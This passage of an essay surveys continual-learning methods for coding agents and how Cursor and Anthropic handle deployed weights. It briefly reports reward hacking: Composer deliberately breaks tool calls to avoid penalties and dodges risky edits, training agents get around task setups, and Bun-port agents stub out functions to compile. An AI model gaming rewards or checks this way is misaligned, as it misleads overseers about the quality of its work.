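N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that read the slot. Suppose one slot receives 50 of 10,000 reads, but 999 of the 1,000 reference batches also read it. Its score is 0.005 × ln(1,001/1,000), or about 0.000005. Another slot receives 20 of the 10,000 reads, but only nine reference batches read it, so its score is 0.002 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.009. Of these two slots, training updates only the second.

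The test used a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts and let 500 slots change at each step. The model learned the facts as well as it did with the other methods, and its score on the older questions fell by 11%, compared with the 71% and 89% above. Choosing slots only by how often the batch used them caused more forgetting.

The method needs a model with a memory layer, and the researchers had pretrained theirs with one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and reports quick learning with minimal forgetting, whereas training all the weights badly damaged the model's arithmetic reasoning. Both studies test whether models learn facts. A developer could store the payroll flag this way, but neither study shows that a model reasons better afterwards.

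### Training while reading

Test-time training updates the weights during use. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues replaced long-range attention with this kind of learning. Their model attends only to the last 8,000 tokens. As it reads, it predicts each next token, and after every 1,000 tokens it takes one step of gradient descent on its errors:

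new W = W − η × (average gradient of the last 1,000 prediction errors)

η is the step size. Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network change. Beside each of them sits a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. Earlier text survives only through its effect on the updated weights.

Ordinary pretraining produces weights that work well as they are, and updating them this way hardly helped. Tandon and colleagues instead chose the starting weights by how well they predicted text after the updates. A model with three billion weights then predicted long texts slightly better than one with full attention, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens.

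The new method failed at exact recall. When the researchers hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, full attention retrieved it 99% of the time and the new method 6%. An agent built this way might absorb a codebase's style but later fail to recall an exact flag such as `--tz=UTC`, though it could look the flag up in a file. The method also starts each new text from the same initial weights, so it holds a long context with less compute but doesn't accumulate experience from one session to the next.

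*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) and *ReTTT* (2026) write an agent's experience into temporary weights while it is still working on a task. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) compares three choices of training text for an agent: its own reasoning and actions, what the environment returned, and a summary of the run so far. Of these, training on the agent's own output can reinforce its mistakes most directly.

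In *AgentOdyssey* (2026), agents built on Qwen3-4B played a simple text adventure. The agent that trained on its experience and also kept a short-term memory made the most progress but did worse on diagnostic questions. In the study's harder game, training on experience was not the best approach.

### A model as its own teacher

A model usually answers well when the relevant text is in its context. Context distillation trains the same model to give those answers without the text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use two copies of one model. The student sees only a question. The teacher also sees an expert's answer to it. The student writes its own answer, and at every token the method compares the two copies' probabilities and moves the student's towards the teacher's. The quantity to reduce is

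D = Σ p(student) × ln(p(student) / p(teacher))

summed over the possible next tokens. Take the SymPy project, where agents tried pytest first although the project uses bin/test. Suppose the student gives pytest a probability of 0.8 and bin/test 0.2, while the teacher, which has read the expert's answer, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then D is 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training brings the student to 0.2 and 0.8, D falls to 0.04. In practice Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results by exchanging the student and teacher in this formula.

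Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy the expert's words, which may be very different from anything it would write itself. The teacher's answers are closer to the model's usual output, so learning from them changes the model less and causes less forgetting.

To test how well the model learned new facts, the researchers used articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it could not have seen before. They asked it direct questions about facts in the articles and indirect questions that depended on those facts, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid.

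| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Shenfeld and colleagues also taught one model three skills in turn: answering science questions, choosing software tools and clinical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill decayed when training moved to the next. With self-distillation, the model kept all three, although they acknowledge that some loss of older abilities remains. Self-distillation takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

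In the tool-choosing test, the untrained model made the right call for 42% of requests, but for all of them when it saw a demonstration. The ability was already within reach, and training removed the need for the demonstration. The trained model also did better on test questions for which it had no demonstration, so it had learned something more general than the examples. But the method can teach only what the model can do with the answer in front of it. A version with three billion weights was too weak a teacher and did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning by four points at seven billion weights and by seven points at 14 billion.

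### Writing the adapter in one pass

Self-distillation still needs a training run for each new body of material. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training a second network to produce a rank-8 adapter from a document in less than a second. They trained it on many documents until the main model, with only the adapter, answered much as it would with the document in context. For a long document, the second network produces one adapter per chunk and joins them, which raises the rank.

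On a standard reading test, a two-billion-weight model with these adapters reached 82.5% of the score it achieved with the text in context. In a simpler test, the model had to retrieve a four-digit number hidden in filler text. It did so almost perfectly from 40,000 tokens, five times the length of its context window, even though the second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. The adapters store the text, and their creators judge them by how close the model comes to its performance with that text in context.

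*Code2LoRA* (2026) applies the idea to software. It cuts a project's files into chunks, turns each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers, and combines these lists into a single description of the repository. A second network turns the description into an adapter for a code model. Another version reads the project's successive changes so that the adapter can stay current as the code changes. A fixed-size description can plausibly capture a project's style, but it seems unlikely to hold every function name in a million lines of code.

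The largest model to receive such adapters is DeepSeek v4 Flash, with 284 billion weights. *Internalizer* (2026) reports that, with an adapter made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 points more than without it. At that accuracy, a ten-token command would come out right about one time in five if errors were independent. The test measured how well the model recited the document, and *Internalizer* says the next step is to measure whether the adapters help with real tasks.

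### Learning from failed repairs

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that keeps its failed repair attempts in context with one that has trained on them. Their paper, *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, is the closest test of what a developer gains from experience.

The researchers first collected experience by having an agent try up to ten times per software task to produce a repair that passed an external check. After each rejection, the agent continued from the code as it had left it, with all its earlier attempts in context. The researchers ran 8 to 12 such series per task and kept one that succeeded after at least one failure. This gave 749 tasks, with records averaging 60 steps and 82,400 tokens.

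Their method is Experience Distillation, or EPD. Like self-distillation, it uses the model as its own teacher. The steps are:

1. The teacher reads a condensed version of the whole record, including the repair that finally passed.
2. The method goes back to each point in the record where the agent had to decide what to do. The teacher, with hindsight, writes what it would do there.
3. The student sees only what the agent had seen up to that point, and trains to produce the teacher's decision.

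The quantity to reduce is

L = −Σ ln p(teacher's decision at step t | record up to step t)

In the payroll example, the record might show that an agent saw two overtime tests fail and opened the overtime code. The teacher, which has read the outcome, chooses at that point to rerun the tests with --tz=UTC. If the student gives that choice a probability of 2%, the step adds 3.9 to L, compared with 0.7 at 50%.

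The teacher makes only one decision at each point, because nobody has seen what would have happened next and finding out would mean running the program again, when the aim is to learn without more trials. Gou and colleagues also tried having a model invent the program's replies. In one text adventure, the invented reply said that the player could not dance there but awarded ten points for dancing, so the teacher next tried singing. On that game, single decisions kept 87% of the benefit of experience, compared with 19% for long invented sequences.

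The main comparison repeated the same tasks from the original code. Gou and colleagues also ran tests on six text adventures. The trained models had no access to the records.

| Model | Repairs accepted, single attempt | Tasks with a success in ten attempts | Text adventures, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.3% | 31.9% | 18.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the records | 8.0% | 39.8% | 17.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17.7% | – | 29.9 |
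| EPD | 51.4% | 80.9% | 43.8 |
| Untrained, with the task's record in context | 76.4% | 86.4% | 45.6 |

The trained model performs worse than the model with the history in context. On software, it achieves 64.8% of the gain from having the history, since (51.4 − 5.3) / (76.4 − 5.3) = 0.648. The gap is much smaller with ten attempts per task, and it nearly disappears on the games. Fine-tuning on the same records produced almost no gain, as the payroll transcript suggests.

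The comparison also favors context, because the untrained model always received the record for the task it was attempting. In *SWE Context Bench*, an agent that had to choose among past summaries found the right one for only 36% of tasks. The EPD model had to produce the right lesson out of 749 without being told which applied. The records total 61.7 million tokens, about sixty times the size of a large context window. Weights have an advantage over context when the records are too large to fit in the window and the model is not told which one it needs. This matters for the refund example, where the difficulty was recalling the bank's delay at the right moment.

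Reinforcement learning reached only 17.7% even though it used about 505 attempts per task, 9.6 times as many as EPD. Gou and colleagues illustrate one cause with a toy game that has 18 possible button sequences, only one of which wins. An agent that remembers its failures needs at most 18 tries. Their model strongly favoured two sequences, and when one of those was the winner, reinforcement learning taught it to win every time. When the winner was a third sequence, groups of 256 tries never included it, so the model had no wins to learn from.

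### Eight repairs

Gou and colleagues examine eight of the software tasks in detail. They chose tasks with a sharp contrast between methods, so the examples show what their method can do but not how often it does so. The untrained model, the fine-tuned model and the model trained by reinforcement learning each failed all ten attempts at every task.

| Project | What needed repair | Attempts until the first success | Accepted with the record in context | Accepted after EPD |
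|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapStore2 | Removing a map filter | 6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Billboard.js | Linked chart tooltips when time axes differ | 6 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Relay | Stopping live subscriptions | 2 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Auth0 SDK | Login cookies too large for one piece | 2 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 9 |
| GraphQL Mesh | Custom names for a schema's root types | 6 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GitHub CLI | Choosing the message for a merge | 5 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
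| Gauge | A parser's recovery and cached state | 2 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Strapi | Relative addresses of media files | 4 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

MapStore2 is a web application for exploring maps. Clicking a feature on the map filters a table, and an x button should remove the filter, but the button did nothing after the user had opened and closed another panel. In its fifth attempt, the agent made the button send an explicit empty value, but the table didn't change because the code that refreshes it ignored empty values. In its sixth attempt, the agent changed that code too, and the repair passed.

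The trained model made both changes without the record. But of the four teacher decisions in its training data that Gou and colleagues quote, two belong to the accepted repair and two return to ideas the agent had already tried without success.

The Relay case is nearer to what Naur meant by a theory of the program. Relay, a library from Meta, kept a background timer running after the part of the page that used it was gone. The agent's first attempt deleted the data along with the timer, which broke a cache that deliberately holds recently used records. Its second attempt listed the records to preserve separately from those in active use, and stopped the timers for every record not in active use. To get this right, a developer has to know that a record can be worth keeping even when nothing is using it.

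That knowledge would also fit in a one-sentence code comment. Gou and colleagues compared training with putting the full record in context, but didn't test a short note. Given how well human-written skills worked on SkillLearnBench, a good note might have provided most of the benefit in a case like this.

### Does the practice carry over?

All of these tests reused tasks the model had practised on. Success on them shows memory, but experience is most useful when it helps with new tasks. Gou and colleagues therefore also tested the model on 494 new software tasks, where its single-attempt success rate rose from 4.6% to 8.8%, or about 21 more tasks solved.

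On the 216 new tasks from repositories or libraries that appeared in the practice set, success rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. On the 278 from unfamiliar repositories, it rose from 4.7% to 8.9%. If training had taught the model how particular projects work, the first group should have gained more. The similar gains suggest that general skills in repairing software carried over, such as following a change through every layer it affects. However, a typical record covers one bug, so the experiment gave the model little chance to learn any one project well.

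The method can also be repeated. Gou and colleagues collected four attempts at each of six text adventures, trained the model, cleared the context and started again from the new weights. After five rounds, the average score had risen from 7.1 to 47.0. This partly answers the worry that distillation only stores what the model has already learned in context, because each round's lessons come from a model that the previous round improved. But every round used the same six games, and none of the experiments measured whether the model lost unrelated abilities.

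The share of the gain that EPD kept on software rose from 31.8% to 64.8% when the teacher wrote 16 versions of its decisions for each record instead of one. But this required generating about 172 million tokens of text, or 230,000 per task.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that a student learns best from its own attempts, but Gou and colleagues found the reverse. When their student wrote the attempts and the teacher only corrected them, the student kept 9% of the gain on one game and 0.4% on another, while EPD kept more than 96% on both. Gou and colleagues suspect that a student without the experience rarely makes the good moves, so the teacher never gets to reinforce them. By contrast, the student in Shenfeld and colleagues' tool test was already right 42% of the time.

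### Stronger teachers and nightly updates

Later in 2026, researchers applied related methods to larger models and standard coding benchmarks. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), the student attempts software tasks and a different model, the teacher, scores its choices token by token. This improved Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4.5-Air on three versions of SWE-bench. Scoring the student's first attempts once, instead of collecting new ones throughout training, still worked and cut computing time by 59% to 73%. In *Distilling Visual Agents from Limited Interaction Experience* (2026), four recorded attempts were similarly enough to raise a small model's success rate on a navigation task from 49% to 82%.

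These students gained skill, but from a teacher that already had it. *SWE-OPD* even transferred coding ability from a DeepSeek model to GLM. A private payroll program has no such teacher until some model or person has learned the program, and the strongest models have no stronger one to learn from. *SWE-OPD* also shows why models need testing during training. In one variant, the training error fell steadily while the model lapsed into severe repetition.

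*Internalized Experience* (2026) examines what a model learns from records of actions and their results, using invented worlds, planning puzzles and code execution. Models trained on sequences of one length tended to do best at that length. A developer who has traced a fault through three functions can usually trace one through six, but a model trained on only one length may not be able to.

*Sleep-Time Training* (2026) states the goal of the payroll example almost exactly. An agent works through day d with the weights θ(d). Overnight, an update rule U turns that day's transcripts H(d) into new weights within a computing budget B(d):

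θ(d+1) = U(θ(d), H(d); B(d))

The rule should maximize expected performance on future tasks without putting old transcripts in later prompts. It uses only the current day's work. In the toy model, this corresponds to training on the new task alone, so the rule has to avoid the result in the third row without replaying earlier work.

What the model learns from an update of this kind can also go out of date. According to the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026), memory in weights is often harder to edit safely than notes. If the team removes the time-zone flag a month later, it may have to discard the whole payroll adapter and lose everything else the adapter learned that month.

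## Why deployed weights stay fixed, and what new releases carry forward

The companies that sell coding agents know about these training methods, but the models behind Claude Code and Codex keep the same weights between releases. Hostile users and forgetting are two reasons. Cost, privacy, testing and safety are others, though some of these four apply only to particular ways of updating a model.

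### The price of a private copy

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If it handles fifty users' requests in a batch, one reading serves all fifty. For example, a simple model might have 32 billion weights of one byte each and run on a chip that reads eight terabytes a second and rents for $3.40 an hour. One reading takes 4 milliseconds, so a million tokens for a single user occupy the chip for 4,000 seconds and cost about $3.80. In a batch of fifty, the same million tokens cost less than 8 cents. A customer with its own version of the weights can't join other customers' batches, so it pays the higher price unless its own agents can fill a batch.

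This is a good argument against private copies of a whole model, but a weaker one against private additions to a common model. The chip's speed and price come from a comment under *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post from early 2026 about how far notes can replace changes to the weights. The commenter calculates that $10 rents the chip for about 10,600 seconds, long enough to read 85 gigabytes a million times. At $10 per million tokens, each customer could therefore have 85 gigabytes of private memory beside the common model. A rank-8 adapter for the 32-billion-weight model would take up roughly an eighth of a gigabyte. The commenter thinks the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to fill such a memory with deep new skills. Models mostly use this kind of memory to look things up.

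Private weights also go out of date. An adapter works only with the weights it modifies, so the customer has to train it again for every new model. Another commenter imagines a model specialised for law, then for one country's law, then for one firm and one department, but thinks few companies do this because general models improve too fast for it to be worth much trouble. Notes don't go out of date in this way, because any later model can read them.

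### Privacy, testing and safety

A shared model trained on the payment team's files might reveal the double charges to a competitor's developer. One commenter on the post points out that businesses can't allow training on all their internal work, and that individuals often don't want it either. Cursor's team plan includes a team-wide privacy mode, according to ChangeRadar's *Cursor*, a page that tracks the product's prices and features.

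Any change to the weights can also make a model worse in unexpected ways. Cursor tests every new version of its coding model, Composer, before release, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. That is manageable for one shared model. A vendor that updated a thousand customers' private models every night would have to run those tests a thousand times a night, and it couldn't see the private code on which each model most needed testing.

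In February 2026, on The New York Times' *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*, Dario Amodei gave the safety reason for keeping weights fixed. Douthat asked how well an agent's alignment, its training to act on human values, would hold up once millions of agents were interacting and learning. Amodei said that current agents have fixed weights, so "it's like it's the same person" each time, and that this has made alignment easier. He said that learning on the job would introduce new alignment problems. He doubted that such learning was necessary and suggested that one way to make AI safe might be to do without it, perhaps under an international treaty. He was sceptical about treaties in general but thought this one was conceivable. That same month, however, he told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning.

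Fixed weights guarantee less than the remark suggests. An agent that has read six months of its own notes may behave differently from the one its developers tested, and the harness experiments showed how much one acquired rule can change an agent's behavior. Notes are at least easier to inspect than weights, and someone can delete a bad one.

### How use reaches the next model

Experience can still get into the weights when the developer trains the next model. Transformer describes this as retraining on everything the model already learned plus the new material, which is slow and expensive. A quicker option is to train a finished model further. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 this way, starting from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

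*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes two phases of training. The model first continues pretraining on mostly code. It then trains on coding tasks inside the same harness customers use. For each task, the system runs a group of attempts, scores them, and adjusts the weights in favour of the better ones, never training on the same prompt twice.

Some of the practice tasks come from real repositories. For Composer 2.5, an agent received a codebase with many tests and had to delete a feature while keeping the rest working. The model in training then had to rebuild the feature and pass the tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. The model found ways around some of these tasks. In one case it worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java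 bytecode to recover an interface.

During training, the model also summarized its own work when an attempt outgrew the context window. The final reward applied to both the summary and the code, so a summary that lost something important tended to lower the reward. Cursor found that this consistently produced fewer errors than a separate compaction prompt, and used far fewer tokens. A released model's weights can therefore reflect practice at writing notes, even though they contain nothing about the customer's project.

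Recorded use is another source of training data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model trained on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, which show how developers work and how agents interact with their environments. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. By the end of November, the product had become Grok Build but kept its harness, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

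The interval between releases limits how soon such lessons arrive. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Grok 4.6 and 4.7 had followed by late November. These five models came out about two months apart on average. Anthropic's pace appears similar, since Epoch AI's board-game results covered Claude Opus 4.8 in July, Opus 5.5 by October and Fable 5.2 by early December. A new release can also bring more than recent experience. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and longer practice on problems that take many hours.

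### New weights every five hours

Cursor also updates some models between named releases. It began with Tab, the autocomplete model, which learns from the suggestions users accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

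0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. In 2025, releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while being interrupted less often.

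In March 2026 Cursor reported applying the method to Composer, which does whole tasks. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of usage data, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, then tests and releases the result. In a controlled comparison with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. The gains in quality are modest, but small gains can add up when a vendor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

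The model also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer began making broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when training on real users than on simulated tasks, but monitoring caught the second habit, and the engineers then had to change the reward.

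The method also depends on quick feedback. Most sessions are short enough for Composer to get feedback within an hour, but a bad refund design may take a year to cause trouble, and by then nobody will connect the trouble with one edit.

### Notes that outlive the model

*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that the model should leave the learning about a particular job in text and let each new release improve on the text it inherits. After every task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context window, and longer documentation that it can open when needed. The post's example is an imaginary Claude 5 with a window of a million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task:

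500,000 tokens for memories ÷ (10 tasks a day × 1,000 tokens a task) = 50 days

About 50 days later, Claude 5.1 is released, takes over the notes and compresses them. The compression and a somewhat longer context window might let it last another 50 days before its successor takes over. According to the post, 10,000 tokens a day is close to a worst case, since most memories could just point to a document. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

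Compression matters a good deal at the higher rate. If each successor can halve everything it inherits, the space for notes has to hold 500,000 new tokens plus half the previous total. That total levels off at a million tokens, so a window of 1.5 million would be enough indefinitely. But if every note shrank equally, a 200-token account of the payday double charges would be down to 25 tokens after three releases, which might still hold the one sentence that matters, and to about six after five. The successor therefore has to choose which notes to leave uncompressed. The playbook that lost nearly all its text in one rewrite is an example of a model choosing badly.

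According to the post, present notes are poor because writing them is hard. The model has to tell which of its knowledge comes from the context and which from its weights, then predict what a fresh copy will need. The post proposes training for this directly. The model would do a task and write notes, a new copy would do another task with those notes, and the reward would depend on both results, with a penalty for length. About 89% of the second tasks would be similar to the first, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. This is an untested sketch, but Composer 2's training on its own summaries is much the same within a single task.

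One commenter objected that notes differ from the long-term memories that reshape an expert's brain. People who rely on notes remember less themselves, and notes take up room that other work needs. The post's author replied that people may need long-term memory only because they can hold about ten things in mind at once, and that a model with a million tokens in view may not need it. The commenter answered that models' attention was often worse than a person's in daily use. The tests of long inputs support the commenter so far, since performance dropped well before the window was full.

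The author also disputed another commenter's claim that models can't learn a game like chess from their context. Claude can learn the rules of a made-up game, play it badly, write down its mistakes, and start the next game with those notes. Agents improved this way at the text games with misleading rules, but only over five or ten games. The commenter replied that the standard was how well the best humans play, and that some skills can't usefully be written down in notes.

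The author also addressed the worry about private data: notes stay with the customer, so nobody has to train on them. Another commenter, who runs a large personal website, recommended that anyone with nothing to hide instead put their documentation online, where the next model's pretraining will pick it up. At the time, Claude Opus 4.6 had a knowledge cutoff of May 2025, less than a year earlier. An open-source project can get part of its history into the weights this way for free.

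### Lessons in batches

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects shared weights to incorporate experience more directly. Agents would do jobs, and a central model would then train in batches on what all of them had learned. The idea came from Beren Millidge. Each agent could be a specialist, with a common core of reasoning ability plus the knowledge its job required.

Patel thinks continual learning will arrive gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3. He predicted that in 2026 some company would release something it called continual learning. This would be real progress, but matching how people learn might take another five to ten years. He doesn't expect the first company to dominate the market, because competitors would see roughly how the feature worked and copy it. He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great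 deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth would seldom see anything the others had missed.

That may be right for consultants, but in software the millionth agent might be the only one working on a particular payment service. It would encounter little new information about Python but a great deal about that service.

Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a model once to use common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to a single company. His example is a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at a dinner with the biologist said this was easy to train for. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a separate training run for every such small task would cost more than it saved.

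### Common tools and private history

CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, draws its tasks from its engineers' sessions. One task is a good example of what a shared model can learn. A program retried a failing operation and succeeded, but still reported failure because a bug in one version of esbuild, a tool that prepares code for release, carried the error over from one attempt to the next. Any team using that version with similar code could hit the bug, so a lesson from one team is useful to the rest. Wrong tool calls are a similar case. When Composer 2.5 tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the training system inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and used the model with the reminder as a teacher for the model without it.

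The eleven-minute retry rule is different because a few thousand tokens of conversation about one bank would make up around a millionth of a batch of billions. Jackson and colleagues say that their training signal is so noisy that it needs large batches to show any progress. The rule is also wrong for almost everyone else. If most teams want a failed charge to go through within seconds, training on all of them together will teach the model to suggest retrying within seconds. Similarly, *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* says that if Anthropic folded successful Claude Code sessions into a new model every month, the result might be a very powerful coding agent, but the post doesn't count this as continual learning.

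Cursor accidentally included an earlier copy of its own private codebase in the training data for Grok 4.5. The company says this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though it doesn't know how large. It left Grok 4.5 out of the benchmark comparison and removed the code from the training data for later models. The accident suggests that training a model on a firm's code helps it with that firm's work, but the copy may also have contained solutions to some of the tasks, in which case the advantage would come at least partly from having seen the answers.

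Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* says the startup Engram wants to go further and train what a team knows into the weights, so that the model has the kind of knowledge of a company that an employee gains over several years. Customers would have to let Engram train on their private material. Engram would also have to repeat the training whenever it moved to a better base model, which could mean every two months at the pace of releases in 2026.

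## How far fixed-weight agents have got in real software projects

Weights trained for one customer are still rare, so the large projects agents have worked on show what fixed weights can do. In August 2025 Conrad Irwin of Zed, which makes a code editor, thought they could do very little. His post, *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software*, describes the loop good engineers work in. They form a mental model of the requirements, write code, form a second mental model of what the code does, and compare them. When the two differ, they change the code or the requirements.

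Irwin granted that language models could write code, run tests and fix problems pointed out to them, but said they could not keep the two mental models clear. They assumed that code they had just written worked. When a test failed, they had to guess whether the code or the test was wrong, and sometimes they deleted everything and started again. A person can put a problem aside, deal with a smaller one and come back, whereas a model just adds more words to its context. Irwin concluded that for anything non-trivial, models could not keep track of enough context to produce a working program, and thought that fixing this would take "a change in how models are built and optimized". Zed's *We're Not Building AI Features for the Money* repeats the claim and says it is still true "to a great extent".

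The complaint about confusion was fair at the time and matches Greenblatt's view of that summer's agents. The claim that agents couldn't build anything non-trivial no longer holds.

### Time horizons

METR's usual measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR first has people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

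chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks has a time horizon of eight hours. On the same curve, it has a 68% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 32% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one.

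The leading models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

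METR had to write harder tasks to measure horizons this long, because most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Growing from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, a bit slower than METR's latest figure. The exact rate is uncertain because the endpoints were measured on different tasks, but horizons have clearly grown.

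The people METR timed on the original tasks were mostly contractors, who presumably had no more experience with the code than the agent did, so a time horizon doesn't compare the model with an experienced maintainer. A 27-hour horizon puts a model level with a capable newcomer who has about three and a half working days. The tasks behind that figure also have answers that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did substantially worse in earlier work when METR judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

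We would learn more about the role of experience from agents with much longer time horizons. A task that takes a person 1,000 hours, or about six months, includes whatever the person learns while doing it, and an agent that finished it would have made up for that learning somehow. Getting from 27 hours to 1,000 takes 5.2 doublings, or about 19 months at the current rate. Yang expects the trend to slow down over that stretch.

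### Eleven days on Bun

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes a package manager, a test runner and other tools. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a year, in the programming language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in May 2026 Sumner used Claude Code to translate all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust, much of it with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from managing memory by hand, and that Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

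Sumner made the main decisions before the agents wrote any code. After moving part of another program from Go to Zig by hand, he had concluded that it was better to port everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code. He also decided that the Rust should read like a line-by-line translation, so that anyone who knew the old code would know the new. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the result into a guide, PORTING.md. Agents worked out from the code's data structures how long each piece of memory had to last, and recorded this in a table for other agents. Sumner read the table over too, and tried the whole procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

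About 50 automated workflows did the rest, with as many as 64 copies of Claude running at once. Typically one copy wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The first full draft didn't compile. The agents worked from the compiler's error messages, about 16,000 in all, and then from the failing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

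For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output, and when something went wrong he had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code himself. Early on, copies of Claude working in the same folder ran Git commands that interfered with one another's changes, so he had those commands forbidden in the workflow. Later, when the goal was to make everything compile, the agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

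Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms. The Linux run had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million checks, and the agents had not skipped or deleted any of them. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the codebase well would have needed about a year. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June.

The developer Tom Lockwood found in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) that by 27 July, nearly 11 weeks after the last Zig release, the Bun team had still not published a numbered release of the Rust version. Open code changes from Bun's bot had grown from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Lockwood suspected that the $165,000 left out much of the cost, and calculated that at $10,000 a day the total would be approaching $800,000.

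The daily figure is a guess, and the number of automatically generated changes is a poor measure of how much is wrong. But the objection to calling the port finished in 11 days is reasonable. Sumner did not call it finished either, and wrote that he was confident enough to merge it but not yet to release it. He also works for the company whose model did the work, so his comparison with three engineers needs some caution. Even if the real cost was five times higher, the agents did in weeks a job that the team would not otherwise have attempted.

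### GitHub's Copilot runtime

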